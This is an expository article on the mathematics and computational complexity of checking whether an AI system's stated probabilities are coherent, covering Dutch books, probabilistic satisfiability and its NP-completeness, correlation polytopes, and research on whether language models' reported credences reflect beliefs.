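# Checking whether an AI system's stated probabilities are coherent: the computational cost, and what reports about its own credences add

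## What it means for stated probabilities to be coherent

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if some probability distribution agrees with all of them. Bruno de Finetti introduced the notion in 1931 for a person who quotes betting odds on uncertain events, and it applies unchanged to an AI system that answers questions with numbers. For example, a user can ask a language model how probable one claim is, then a second claim, then both together, and then how sure the model is of its first answer. Whether the answers are coherent is a mathematical question that can be settled without knowing which claims are true. The amount of computation required varies enormously with the kinds of statement in the set.

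A system that gives claim A a probability of 0.7, claim B 0.6, and "A and B" 0.2 is incoherent, although each number looks reasonable alone. Together they imply that the probability of at least one claim being true is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1 (the subtraction removes the cases that the sum counts twice), and no probability can exceed 1. With A at 0.7 and B at 0.6, "A and B" must have a probability of at least 0.3.

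Basic claims, such as A and B, are true or false, and the analysis does not break them down further. Formulas combine them with "and", "or" and "not". A world assigns true or false to every basic claim, so two basic claims give four worlds and n give 2ⁿ. A distribution gives each world a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of a formula is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) sets up the problem this way. Each probability the system states is a report, and a list of reports is coherent if some distribution reproduces every report exactly.

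In the example, the reports determine the weight of every possible world. The world where both claims hold must weigh 0.2, which leaves 0.5 for "A without B" and 0.4 for "B without A". These three weights add up to 1.1, so the world where both claims fail would have to weigh −0.1. If the system had answered 0.4 for "A and B", the four weights would have been 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the list would have been coherent.

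Whether a set of probabilities is coherent depends on which worlds count as possible. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates*, uses three claims as an example: Brazil will win the next football World Cup, Spain will win it, and France will win it. Logic alone allows eight worlds, but the tournament can have only one winner, which leaves four. A system that gave each team 0.5 would be coherent over the eight worlds and incoherent over the four. Someone has to supply the one-winner rule, usually as an extra formula with probability 1.

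A set of stated probabilities can be incoherent even when no two of them conflict. Finger describes a doctor who supposes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, while population data show each gene in 60% of patients. This amounts to six stated probabilities: 1 for each of "gene 1 or gene 2", "gene 1 or gene 3" and "gene 2 or gene 3", and 0.6 for each gene. Any five of these are coherent, but all six together are not, because the doctor's hypothesis requires an average of at least two genes per patient and the three gene probabilities add up to an average of 1.8.

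### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti defined coherence through betting, with each report treated as a price. A reporter who says 0.7 for A will buy or sell, for 0.7, a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. An opponent chooses the size and direction of every bet. A Dutch book is a set of these bets on which the reporter loses money in every world. By de Finetti's theorem, a finite list of reports is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists.

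Suppose the reporter gives probability 0.7 to A, 0.6 to B and 0.2 to "A and B". The opponent sells the reporter a ticket on A and a ticket on B for a total of 1.3, and buys a ticket on "A and B" for 0.2, so the reporter pays a net 1.1. The reporter's net payout from the tickets is 1 if at least one of A and B is true and 0 if neither is, so the reporter loses at least 0.1 in every case.

| World | Weight the reports require | Reporter's balance |
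|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| A true, B false | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| A false, B true | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| A false, B false | −0.1 | −1.1 |

One direction of the theorem says that if some distribution matches every report, there is no Dutch book. The proof is short. If we weight the worlds by that distribution, each ticket pays on average what it costs, so the reporter's average balance is zero whatever stakes the opponent picks. A Dutch book would make the balance negative in every world, so the average could not be zero.

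For the other direction, Mundici defines a matrix M with one row for each world and one column for each report. Each entry is the reported probability minus the truth value of the claim in that world (1 for true, 0 for false). If the vector s holds the opponent's stakes, then Ms gives the reporter's balance in each world. By Gordan's theorem, a classical result about linear inequalities, either some s makes every entry of Ms negative, or there are weights u, none negative and not all zero, with uᵀM = 0. The first case is a Dutch book. Without one, the second case must hold, and dividing the weights by their sum turns them into a distribution over worlds. Each column of uᵀM = 0 then means that the report equals the total weight of the worlds where its claim is true, so the distribution matches the reports.

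The same mathematics appears in finance, where it links the absence of riskless profit to the existence of consistent prices. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) presents the two theorems as one theorem with two interpretations, the first about belief and the second about prices. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) apply the betting version by scoring a model on the largest profit an opponent could guarantee per unit staked. This profit equals the incoherence distance, which is the smallest change that would make the model's stated probabilities coherent, measured by the probability that changes most.

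Philosophers have also used the theorem to argue that a rational agent's degrees of belief must obey the probability axioms. This Dutch book argument is much less secure than the theorem itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an incoherent agent can refuse to bet, and that an opponent who reversed all the bets would give the agent a sure gain. Kennedy and Chihara added in 1979 that the opponent may need to know a very complicated logical truth to construct the book. Their objection is about computation, since an agent is in no danger from a sure loss that nobody can find. None of these objections stops the theorem from serving as a test of whether a list of probabilities is coherent.

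### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

A coherent forecaster can be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. The probabilities this forecaster states are all 0 or 1 and all fit a single possible world, so no Dutch book exists against the forecaster.

Coherence is also different from calibration. A forecaster is calibrated on a set of questions if, for each probability p it states, a fraction p of the claims given that probability turn out true. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) observe that a model which always states its own overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, though its answers carry no information about any particular question. Such a model can easily be incoherent. Suppose six of the ten claims on a list are true and the model gives each a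 probability of 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated on the list, but if the list contains both a claim and its negation, those two probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of the 1 that coherence requires.

An evaluator can check today whether forecasts about 2040 are coherent, because coherence, unlike accuracy and calibration, does not depend on outcomes. However, the result applies only to the questions asked. Another question can expose a conflict in a list of answers that had seemed coherent, but it cannot remove a conflict that is already there.

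### What it means for the check to be hard

The computational problem is to decide whether a list of formulas, each with a probability attached, is coherent. Computer scientists call this probabilistic satisfiability, or PSAT. Richer versions of the problem also allow conditional probabilities, independence claims and nested reports. The obvious method is to give each world an unknown weight and solve the resulting linear equations, but thirty basic claims already give more than a billion worlds.

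Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Here, that size is the number of symbols needed to write down the formulas and the digits of their probabilities. The theory usually considers the worst case, which is the input of each size that needs the most time or memory. A problem can therefore be hard in this sense even if most of the lists people write down are easy.

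The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the problems where every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number seems to be slow, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. coNP contains the problems where every no answer has a short, quickly checkable proof. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, so it includes both NP and coNP. The class ∃R, the "existential theory of the reals", contains the problems that can be quickly translated into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It lies between NP and PSPACE, and it is relevant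 here because independence claims involve multiplying unknown weights together. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class.

PSAT is NP-complete, so a coherent list always has a short proof of its coherence. A Dutch book proves that a list is incoherent, but although its stakes may take only a line to write down, verifying it means confirming that the reporter loses in all 2ⁿ worlds. This difficulty can arise even with a single report. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers an agent who has no idea whether some statement is a logical truth, and for whom a confidence of 0.5 seems sensible. If the statement is a logical truth, 0.5 is incoherent, but finding that out means determining whether the statement holds in every world.

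The hardness results here assume that P and NP differ, which most researchers believe but no one has proved. If the two classes were equal, PSAT would have a polynomial-time algorithm. The question was still open on December 3, 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that Anthropic and, a few hours later, OpenAI had proved that the classes VP and VNP differ. Leslie Valiant made that conjecture in 1979 about an algebraic analogue of P and NP. Many experts saw proving it as a necessary step before resolving P versus NP, but whether it brings an answer any closer is unknown.

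### Reports about one's own credences

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. Cr(A) = 0.9 means that a system reports a credence of 0.9 in A. The claim in brackets may itself be about a credence. For example, "I am 70% sure that my credence in A is 0.8" becomes Cr(Cr(A) = 0.8) = 0.7, a nested report of depth two. Each world must then specify the system's credence in A as well as whether A is true, because the truth of A doesn't determine the credence.

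Suppose the same system puts its remaining 30% on its credence in A being 0.5. The credences it thinks it may have then average 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, while its direct answer was 0.9. Whether this is incoherent depends on what principle, if any, ties the two levels together. If there is none, the answers are coherent. If a credence must equal the average of the credences one thinks one may have, the direct answer should have been 0.71. If anyone who has a credence must be certain of having it, the system was already incoherent when it put 70% on its credence being 0.8.

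### Reports and beliefs

A coherence check can only test a set of reports. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish three ways of getting them from a language model: ask it for a number, ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes back, or read the probability it assigns to the word "True" as its next output. Whether the reports are coherent can depend on the method used and on which reports are checked together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found frequent violations of basic probability rules when the reports came from different conversations, but found that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. The mathematics does not determine which method or grouping to use, since the formal systems in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* are compatible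 with every common interpretation of probability.

Researchers disagree about whether the reports express beliefs. The best evidence that they do comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, in which Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models sixteen differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and social-science forecasting. Some questions asked for probabilities and others for decisions or bets. For the most capable models, a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the others well, and one plainly stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive and warn that the measuring techniques might miss credences even if they exist. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*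 (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni in which models' reported credences break basic axioms of probability. It also cites Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal that coherence is one of the conditions for having beliefs, along with accuracy, uniformity and use. However, incoherence alone seems weak grounds for denying belief. People are incoherent too, as Smolin and Wilder note, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) allows that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that do not form a probability distribution. The measurement may also be at fault, since by Matta and colleagues' reasoning a violation refutes only the combined hypothesis that the beliefs are coherent and that the reports convey them faithfully. Smolin and Wilder's result makes a capable model's stated probability good evidence of how that model will answer and choose, though they concede that a sceptic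 could accept all their findings and still decline to call the hidden number a belief.

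## A list of plain probabilities over logical formulas

The simplest lists contain only reports of the form "formula F has probability p". George Boole studied such lists in *The Laws of Thought* (1854), where he tried to calculate the probability of one event from the probabilities of others connected with it. One of his problems was to find the probability that at least one of several events happens, given the probability of each. The answer cannot be smaller than the largest of the given probabilities or greater than their sum. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, credit Maurice Fréchet with showing that these bounds are the best possible. They trace the modern treatment to Theodore Hailperin, who observed in 1965 that linear programming gives the best bounds on the probability of any formula, given the probabilities of any other formulas.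 Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to linear equations and inequalities.

Nils Nilsson brought the problem to artificial intelligence in 1986. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) repeats his example, in which A has probability 0.8, B has probability 0.3, and the question is whether "A implies B" can have probability 0.6. It cannot, because the implication fails when A is true and B is false, which has probability at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the implication has probability at most 0.5. The paper treats Nilsson's question as the decision problem PSAT and proves that it is NP-complete.

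### One unknown for every world

Nilsson's formulation gives each world an unknown weight. Each report then contributes one equation, in which the weights of the worlds where its formula is true add up to the reported probability. One more equation makes all the weights add up to 1, and no weight may be negative. For k reports about n basic claims, the system in matrix form is

Vw = p, w ≥ 0.

Here w contains the 2ⁿ unknown weights, and p contains the number 1 followed by the k reported probabilities. The matrix V has k + 1 rows and 2ⁿ columns. Its first row is all ones. In the remaining rows, an entry is 1 if the row's formula is true in the column's world and 0 if it is false. The list is coherent exactly when the system has a solution.

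Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the claims A, B and C, and 0.9 to each of "A differs from B", "B differs from C" and "A differs from C". Two claims differ if exactly one of them is true. The table shows the equations for this list, with one column for each world. In the world TTF, A and B are true and C is false.

| Formula | TTT | TTF | TFT | TFF | FTT | FTF | FFT | FFF | Required total |
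|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (all worlds) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A differs from B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B differs from C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A differs from C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
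| Sum of the three "differs" rows | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.7 |

The probabilities for each pair of claims are coherent on their own. For A and B, a distribution can assign 0.45 to each of the two cases where their truth values differ and 0.05 to each of the two where they agree. A and B then each have a probability of 0.5, and "A differs from B" has a probability of 0.9. The same weights work for the other pairs.

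The conflict appears only when all three pairs are considered together. Each claim is either true or false, so at least two of the three must have the same truth value. This means that in every world, either two of the "differs" formulas are true or none are, as the last row of the table shows. Their probabilities can therefore add up to at most 2, but the reported probabilities add up to 2.7.

The same sum yields a Dutch book. The opponent sells the reporter a ticket on each "differs" formula for 0.9, or 2.7 in total. Together the tickets pay 2 in six of the worlds and nothing in TTT and FFF, so the reporter loses 0.7 or 2.7. The stakes are multipliers for the rows of the table, 1 for each "differs" row and 0 for the rest, so the opponent needs no bets on A, B or C themselves. Every Dutch book combines the equations for the reports in this way into a single equation that no non-negative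 weights adding up to 1 can satisfy.

Lowering each of the three "differs" reports by about 0.23, to 2/3, would make the list coherent, since a distribution with 1/6 on each of the six middle worlds then matches every report. At least one report must move this far, because three numbers that add up to at most 2 cannot all be above 2/3. This incoherence distance of 0.23 equals the opponent's guaranteed profit per ticket (0.7 divided by 3), in line with the equality that Andrews and Sarkar use to score language models. The system could instead keep two of the reports at 0.9 and lower the third to 0.2 or less, because if A nearly always differs from B, and B from C, then A and C must usually agree.

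### A short proof that a list is coherent

Every coherent list has a short proof of its coherence, even though a distribution over 2ⁿ worlds can be far too long to write down. Georgakopoulos and colleagues derived this proof from a standard fact about linear systems, known in geometry as Carathéodory's theorem. If the system has a solution, it has one in which at most k + 1 worlds have positive weight. Results of this kind are called small-model properties.

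To see why it holds, suppose a solution gives positive weight to more than k + 1 worlds. The columns for these worlds outnumber the rows of the matrix, so they are linearly dependent, and some set of adjustments to the weights, not all zero, leaves every equation satisfied. The adjustments add up to zero because the total weight stays at 1, so at least one of them is negative. Scaling them up until a weight first reaches zero gives a solution that uses at least one fewer world. Repeating this step leads to a solution with at most k + 1 worlds.

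For example, suppose a list contains only two reports, which give A and B a probability of 0.5 each. One solution gives each of the four worlds a weight of 0.25. If we take equal weight from each of the two worlds where A and B differ and split it equally between the two where they agree, the probabilities of A and B don't change. Moving all the weight this way leaves a solution with only two worlds, with 0.5 on "both true" and 0.5 on "both false".

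The weights must also be short enough to write down. Once no more worlds can be removed, the remaining columns are linearly independent, so the weights are the only solution of a small system of equations. By Cramer's rule, each weight is a ratio of two determinants, and the determinant of a small matrix with short entries has few digits. *The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics* (Kokkinis, 2019) gives an explicit bound that also covers inequalities. If a system of r equations or inequalities has integer coefficients of at most l bits each, then some solution has at most r positive weights, each a fraction of at most 2(rl + r log₂ r + 1) bits.

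If a system gives 100 reports to two decimal places, multiplying the equations by 100 produces 101 equations with whole-number coefficients of at most 7 bits. By Kokkinis's bound, each weight then takes fewer than 2,800 bits. A certificate of coherence consists of at most 101 worlds with their weights, even if the reports concern thousands of basic claims. To check it, a computer evaluates the 100 formulas in each world and adds up the weights. The philosopher Pitowsky (1991), in *Correlation polytopes*, points out that the certificate could list only the worlds, because a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming can then find the weights.

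Many lists need fewer worlds than the bound allows. Finger gives an example with inequalities, based on three observers' reports about an ant colony. One observer reports that at least 75% of the ants have mandibles or can carry pieces of leaves. Another reports that at most a third have mandibles or cannot carry leaves, and the last reports that at most 15% have mandibles. Finger uses a distribution over all four types of ant to show that the reports are coherent. Two types are enough, since the reports also hold if 80% of the ants can carry leaves but have no mandibles and 20% have neither feature.

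Finding the smallest certificate is itself a hard problem. In *Hardness of some optimization problems over correlation polyhedra*, Caprara, Furini and colleagues (2026) studied lists that report the probabilities of single claims and of pairs. They proved that even when such a list is known to be coherent, it is NP-hard to decide whether a distribution over a given number of worlds can match it.

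### Why PSAT is hard

The short certificates place PSAT in NP. PSAT is also as hard as any problem in NP, even when every reported probability is 1. A distribution that gives every formula probability 1 must give zero weight to any world in which some formula is false, so every world with positive weight makes all the formulas true. *A Geometric Presentation of Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Morales-Luna, 2018) states this as a condition on the support of the distribution. Conversely, if some world makes all the formulas true, a distribution can put all its weight on that world. Such a list is therefore coherent exactly when some world makes all its formulas true. Deciding whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem (SAT), the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

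The difficulty in this proof comes entirely from the logic, not the probabilities. But PSAT can be hard even when the formulas are simple enough to make SAT easy. Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that PSAT remains NP-complete when each clause has at most two literals, where a literal is a basic claim or its negation and a clause joins literals with "or". SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm for such clauses.

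They proved this by translating another NP-complete problem, the three-colouring of graphs, into PSAT. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. The problem is to decide whether one can give each point one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. For each point u, the translation has three basic claims, u₁, u₂ and u₃, where uᵢ means that u has colour i. The list contains these reports:

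- Each of u₁, u₂ and u₃ has probability 1/3.
- "Not u₁ or not u₂" has probability 1, and so do the matching clauses for the other two pairs of colours, so u never has two colours.
- For each line between points u and v and each colour i, "not uᵢ or not vᵢ" has probability 1, so u and v never share a colour.

Suppose the list is coherent. The three colours of a point exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1, so each point has exactly one colour in every world with positive weight. Each of these worlds is a correct colouring. Conversely, suppose a correct colouring exists. Replacing colour 1 by 2, 2 by 3 and 3 by 1 gives another correct colouring, and repeating the replacement gives a third. Putting probability 1/3 on each of these colourings gives every point each colour with probability 1/3, so the list is coherent.

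The translation needs the probabilities of 1/3 because, without them, a world in which no point has any colour would satisfy all the other reports. Ruling that world out in pure logic requires the clause "u₁ or u₂ or u₃", which has three literals and which no set of two-literal clauses can express. Three probabilities that add up to 1 have the same effect. For a graph of four points, each joined to all the others, the translation produces 42 reports. They are incoherent because the four points need four colours, but leaving out the three reports about any one line makes the remaining 39 coherent.

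Kaski and colleagues cite a stronger result by Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, who showed that PSAT stays hard even if the two-literal clauses contain no negations. SAT is trivial for such clauses, since making every basic claim true satisfies them all.

PSAT with two-literal clauses becomes easy when the connections between the claims contain no cycles. Two basic claims are connected if they appear in the same clause, and if these connections form a tree, the method of Georgakopoulos and colleagues decides coherence in polynomial time. The "differs" example shows how a cycle can cause trouble. Without the report on "A differs from C", the three claims would form a chain, and separate distributions for A with B and for B with C would fit together whenever they agreed on B. One could choose the truth value of A, then B according to its probabilities given A, then C according to its probabilities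 given B. The third report connects A to C and completes a cycle, and values chosen this way may not give "A differs from C" its reported probability.

### Probabilities of single claims and pairs

The "differs" example belongs to a larger family of lists, which give the probability of each of n claims and of the conjunction of each pair. Writing P(A) for the reported probability of A, we have

P(A differs from B) = P(A) + P(B) − 2P(A and B).

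Once the probabilities of A and B are fixed, the probability of "A differs from B" therefore determines the probability of "A and B", and vice versa. In the example, each conjunction has a probability of 0.05. Georgakopoulos and his co-authors did not know whether checking such pairwise lists was NP-complete, but Pitowsky proved in 1991 that it is.

Pitowsky treats a pairwise list as a point with n(n + 1)/2 coordinates, one for each report. Each world is also a point in this space, where each coordinate is a truth value, 0 or 1. The coherent lists are the weighted averages of these 2ⁿ points, and they form a solid with flat faces that Pitowsky calls the correlation polytope. Each face corresponds to an inequality that every coherent list satisfies, and an incoherent list violates at least one of these inequalities.

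For two claims, the inequalities are the familiar ones: P(A and B) is at least 0, at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, and no greater than P(A) or P(B). For three claims, these conditions apply to each pair, and there are four more. One of them is

P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) ≤ 1.

In the example, the left side is 1.5 − 0.15 = 1.35. Doubling both sides of the inequality gives the rule that the three "differs" probabilities add up to at most 2. The remaining inequalities mean that none of the three "differs" probabilities can exceed the sum of the other two, just as no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined. Pitowsky showed that a list of this type that meets all these conditions is coherent, because some value of P(A and B and C) always makes the weights of all eight worlds non-negative. The same inequalities are important in the debate about how to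 interpret quantum theory, where they are associated with John Bell and Eugene Wigner.

Larger lists must satisfy additional inequalities. Among five claims, at most six of the ten pairs can differ, which happens when three claims are true and two are false or the reverse. If each claim has a probability of 0.5 and each pair differs with probability 0.65, the ten "differs" probabilities add up to 6.5, which is more than six, so the list is incoherent. However, the reports about any four of the claims are coherent. Similar lists exist for seven claims, nine claims and so on, where the conflict appears only when all the claims are considered together. An evaluator who checks answers in groups of any fixed size will therefore miss some incoherent lists.

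Pitowsky's hardness proof also starts from three-colouring, but the list may now contain only single claims and pairs. The proof uses claims of the form "point u has colour i" and "neither end of this line has colour i", and it puts them in groups of three. Each point has a group containing its three colour claims. Each combination of a line and a colour also has a group, containing the claims that the first end has the colour, that the second end has it, and that neither does. A correct colouring makes exactly one claim true in each group.

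The reported probabilities come from an imaginary lottery that picks one claim at random from each of the m groups. A claim counts as true if the lottery picks it in every group that contains it. The probability of each claim, and of each pair of claims, then depends only on which groups contain them, so one can calculate it without knowing whether the graph has a correct colouring.

One more claim, S, is true when every group contains a true claim, which makes the outcome a correct colouring. Each correct colouring corresponds to one of the lottery's 3ᵐ equally likely outcomes, so if there are J correct colourings, S has probability J/3ᵐ in the lottery. Since J is unknown, Pitowsky's list gives S a probability of 1/3ᵐ instead. The colours are interchangeable, so each claim about colours holds in a third of the correct colourings, and its joint probability with S is therefore a third of S's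 probability. An extra claim for each group, true when the group contains a true claim, allows the pairwise reports to connect S to all the groups.

If the graph has no correct colouring, S cannot have a positive probability, so the list is incoherent. If it has J correct colourings, we can mix the original lottery, with weight 1/J, and a version in which S is always false, with the remaining weight. The mixture gives S a probability of exactly 1/3ᵐ and matches the rest of the list, so the list is coherent. A single coherence check therefore answers the colouring question. Caprara and colleagues contrast direct translations like this one with proofs that rely on the general equivalence of optimisation and membership, and such proofs may need many checks to answer one question.

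Checking one more report against a pairwise list can be hard even if the list is already known to be coherent. Kaski and colleagues proved this for the claim that at least one of the listed events happens, which is the claim in Boole's problem. For such a list, it is NP-hard to compute either the lowest or the highest probability this claim can have, or to decide whether a particular value is possible.

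A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose five claims are arranged in a ring, each has probability 0.2, and neighbours are never true together. At most two claims can be true at once, and the average number of true claims is 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the probability that at least one is true must be at least 0.5. A distribution that puts 0.1 on each of the five pairs of non-neighbours reaches this minimum. For a general graph with n points, where each claim has probability 1/n, the minimum is the graph's fractional chromatic number divided by n. This number is a relaxed version of the number of colours a graph needs, and it is NP-hard to compute.

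### Comparisons and combinations of reports

A system can also make statements about probabilities without giving a number for each formula. For example, it might state that A is at least twice as probable as B, or that one of two claims has a probability above 0.9. *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* (Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, 1990) develops a logic that covers such statements. It uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine linear inequalities between the probabilities of formulas, such as P(A) − 2P(B) ≥ 0. PSAT is the special case in which "and" joins a list of equations.

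The logic distinguishes statements that are easy to confuse in ordinary language. "P(A) > 0.9 or P(B) > 0.9" is true only if at least one of the two claims is very probable, whereas "P(A or B) > 0.9" is also true when A and B are mutually exclusive and each has a probability of 0.5.

Deciding whether any distribution makes a statement in this logic true is still NP-complete, which Halpern and Pucella (2002) call somewhat surprising. The proof extends the argument for PSAT. A certificate lists which basic inequalities hold and which fail, in a combination that makes the whole statement true. When an inequality fails, the opposite inequality holds, so the combination amounts to a list of linear inequalities about the weights of the worlds. If that list has a solution, the small-model property guarantees one with few worlds and short weights, which the certificate also includes. A statement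 with many uses of "or" may have exponentially many combinations that make it true, but only one has to be in the certificate.

Fagin and colleagues showed that the complexity is the same for a more general version of the logic, in which some events have no definite probability. This version corresponds to Dempster–Shafer belief functions, which allow the degrees of belief in a claim and in its negation to add up to less than 1. Neither version allows products of probabilities, which are needed to state that events are independent.

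### Why incoherence is harder to prove

A Dutch book, the natural proof of incoherence, can also be short, because its stakes never need more than a polynomial number of digits. But it must make the reporter lose in all 2ⁿ worlds, so a single world in which the reporter breaks even refutes it, whereas checking a certificate of coherence requires looking at only k + 1 worlds.

Sometimes a general argument can replace checking every world. In the "differs" example, the argument is that three claims cannot all differ from one another. Finger gives a similar book against the doctor with the three-gene hypothesis. The opponent sells the doctor a ticket on each of the three "gene i or gene j" formulas for 1 and buys a ticket on each gene from the doctor for 0.6. The doctor loses 0.2 if the patient has one or two of the genes, and 1.2 if the patient has none or all three. The loss depends only on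 the number of genes, so the eight worlds don't need to be checked separately. Both arguments rely on the symmetry of the list, which most lists lack.

Without such a shortcut, checking even a very simple book can be as hard as proving that a set of formulas is unsatisfiable. Suppose every report is 1 and the opponent sells the reporter one ticket on each of the k formulas, for a total of k. The reporter recovers the full price only in a world where all the formulas are true, so these bets form a Dutch book exactly when no such world exists. Kennedy and Chihara's objection to the Dutch book argument, that the opponent may need to know a very complicated logical truth, applies here.

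With arbitrary stakes, the checker must find the world that is best for the reporter and confirm that the reporter still loses there. Georgakopoulos and colleagues recognised this search as MAXSAT, a known problem in which each clause has a weight, possibly negative, and the task is to find the world where the true clauses have the greatest total weight. MAXSAT is NP-hard even for clauses with two literals. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also showed that a MAXSAT algorithm can decide PSAT by solving a polynomial number of MAXSAT problems on the same clauses, and practical solvers use this connection.

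Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that no type of certificate can give every incoherent list a short, quickly checkable proof of its incoherence. If one did, PSAT would belong to coNP as well as NP, and because PSAT is NP-complete, the two classes would be equal. The assumption that they differ is at least as strong as the assumption that P and NP differ, since P = NP would imply NP = coNP.

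The same reasoning limits how useful inequalities like those for three claims can be. If an evaluator had a complete set of them and could quickly confirm that any given inequality belonged to it, one violated inequality would be a short proof of incoherence. Pitowsky had some reason to look for such a set, because renaming the claims or negating some of them turns one valid inequality into others. There are n! × 2ⁿ ways to do this for n claims, and the four extra inequalities for three claims are all versions of a single one. He proposed a family of inequalities that includes all those described above and conjectured that it was complete. He then showed that the conjecture would imply NP = coNP, and concluded that it was probably false. Even deciding whether a given inequality corresponds to a face of the polytope is not in NP unless NP = coNP.

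## Long lists and rounded numbers: what can be computed in practice

The NP-completeness of PSAT is a worst-case result, so an evaluator may still be able to check a particular list quickly. If the evaluator can write out every possible world, the check is a linear program with one unknown per world, which standard software solves in time polynomial in the number of worlds and reports. Logical constraints often leave few worlds. For example, reports about the winner of a 32-team tournament need only 32 unknowns. The stock-return questions that Andrews and Sarkar asked language models never involve more than 256 worlds.

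A short list of reports is manageable even if it mentions many basic claims. Worlds that make the same reported formulas true have identical columns in the linear program, so they can share one unknown, and k reports never need more than 2ᵏ unknowns. *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities* (Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues, 1999) describes how to build the program this way. Each pattern of true and false among the reported formulas needs one satisfiability check to determine whether any world produces it. Twelve reports about a thousand basic claims therefore take at most 4,096 checks. With a hundred reports about a hundred claims, there are 2¹⁰⁰ worlds and 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, too many to go through either one by one.

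### Column generation

A coherent list of k reports needs at most k + 1 worlds, so almost all the columns of the full linear program are unnecessary. The hard part is finding the useful ones. Column generation, a standard technique in linear programming, starts with a few worlds and adds others one at a time.

Finger gives a version that first separates the logic from the probabilities. Suppose a list gives a compound formula F a probability of 0.7. The algorithm introduces a new basic claim y, adds the formula "y exactly when F" with probability 1, and moves the 0.7 to y. After this step, every report below 1 concerns a single basic claim, and the remaining formulas are all certain. A world is permitted if it makes all the certain formulas true, and forbidden otherwise. The algorithm then works as follows:

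1. Sort the k reports from the most to the least probable. Start with k + 1 worlds: one where none of the reported claims is true, one where only the most probable claim is true, one where the top two are true, and so on. Some weights on these worlds always match the reports, but some of the worlds may be forbidden.
2. Solve the small linear program for the current worlds. It finds the weights that match every report and put as little total weight as possible on forbidden worlds. If that total is zero, the list is coherent.
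3. Otherwise, take the dual prices from the solution. There is one price for each equation, and it measures how fast the minimum would change if the number on the right-hand side of the equation changed.
4. Search for a permitted world in which the prices of the true claims, plus the price of the equation for the total weight, add up to more than zero. If there is one, add it and return to step 2. If there is none, no further world can reduce the forbidden weight, and the list is incoherent.

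The doctor's three-gene hypothesis is a small example. Each gene has probability 0.6, and a world is permitted if the patient has at least two of the genes. In the table, "1, 3" means the world where the patient has only genes 1 and 3.

| Round | Worlds in the program | Least forbidden weight | Price of the total | Prices of genes 1, 2 and 3 | World found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no genes; 1; 1, 2; 1, 2, 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0, −1, 0 | 1, 3 |
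| 2 | the same and 1, 3 | 0.4 | 1 | −1, 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | the same and 2, 3 | 0.1 | 1 | −½, −½, −½ | none |

At first, the only weights that match the reports are 0.4 on the world with no genes and 0.6 on the world with all three. The prices add up to more than zero only in worlds without gene 2, and the only permitted one has genes 1 and 3. Adding that world doesn't yet reduce the forbidden weight, but it changes the prices, and the next search finds the world with genes 2 and 3. The program can now put 0.3 on each pair of genes and only 0.1 on the world with no genes. Reducing this further would take a permitted world where 1 minus half the number of genes is positive. Such a world would have fewer than two genes, which the hypothesis excludes, so the last 0.1 can't be removed and the list is incoherent.

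The final prices also give the stakes of a Dutch book. An opponent who buys half a ticket on each gene gains at least 0.1 in every permitted world.

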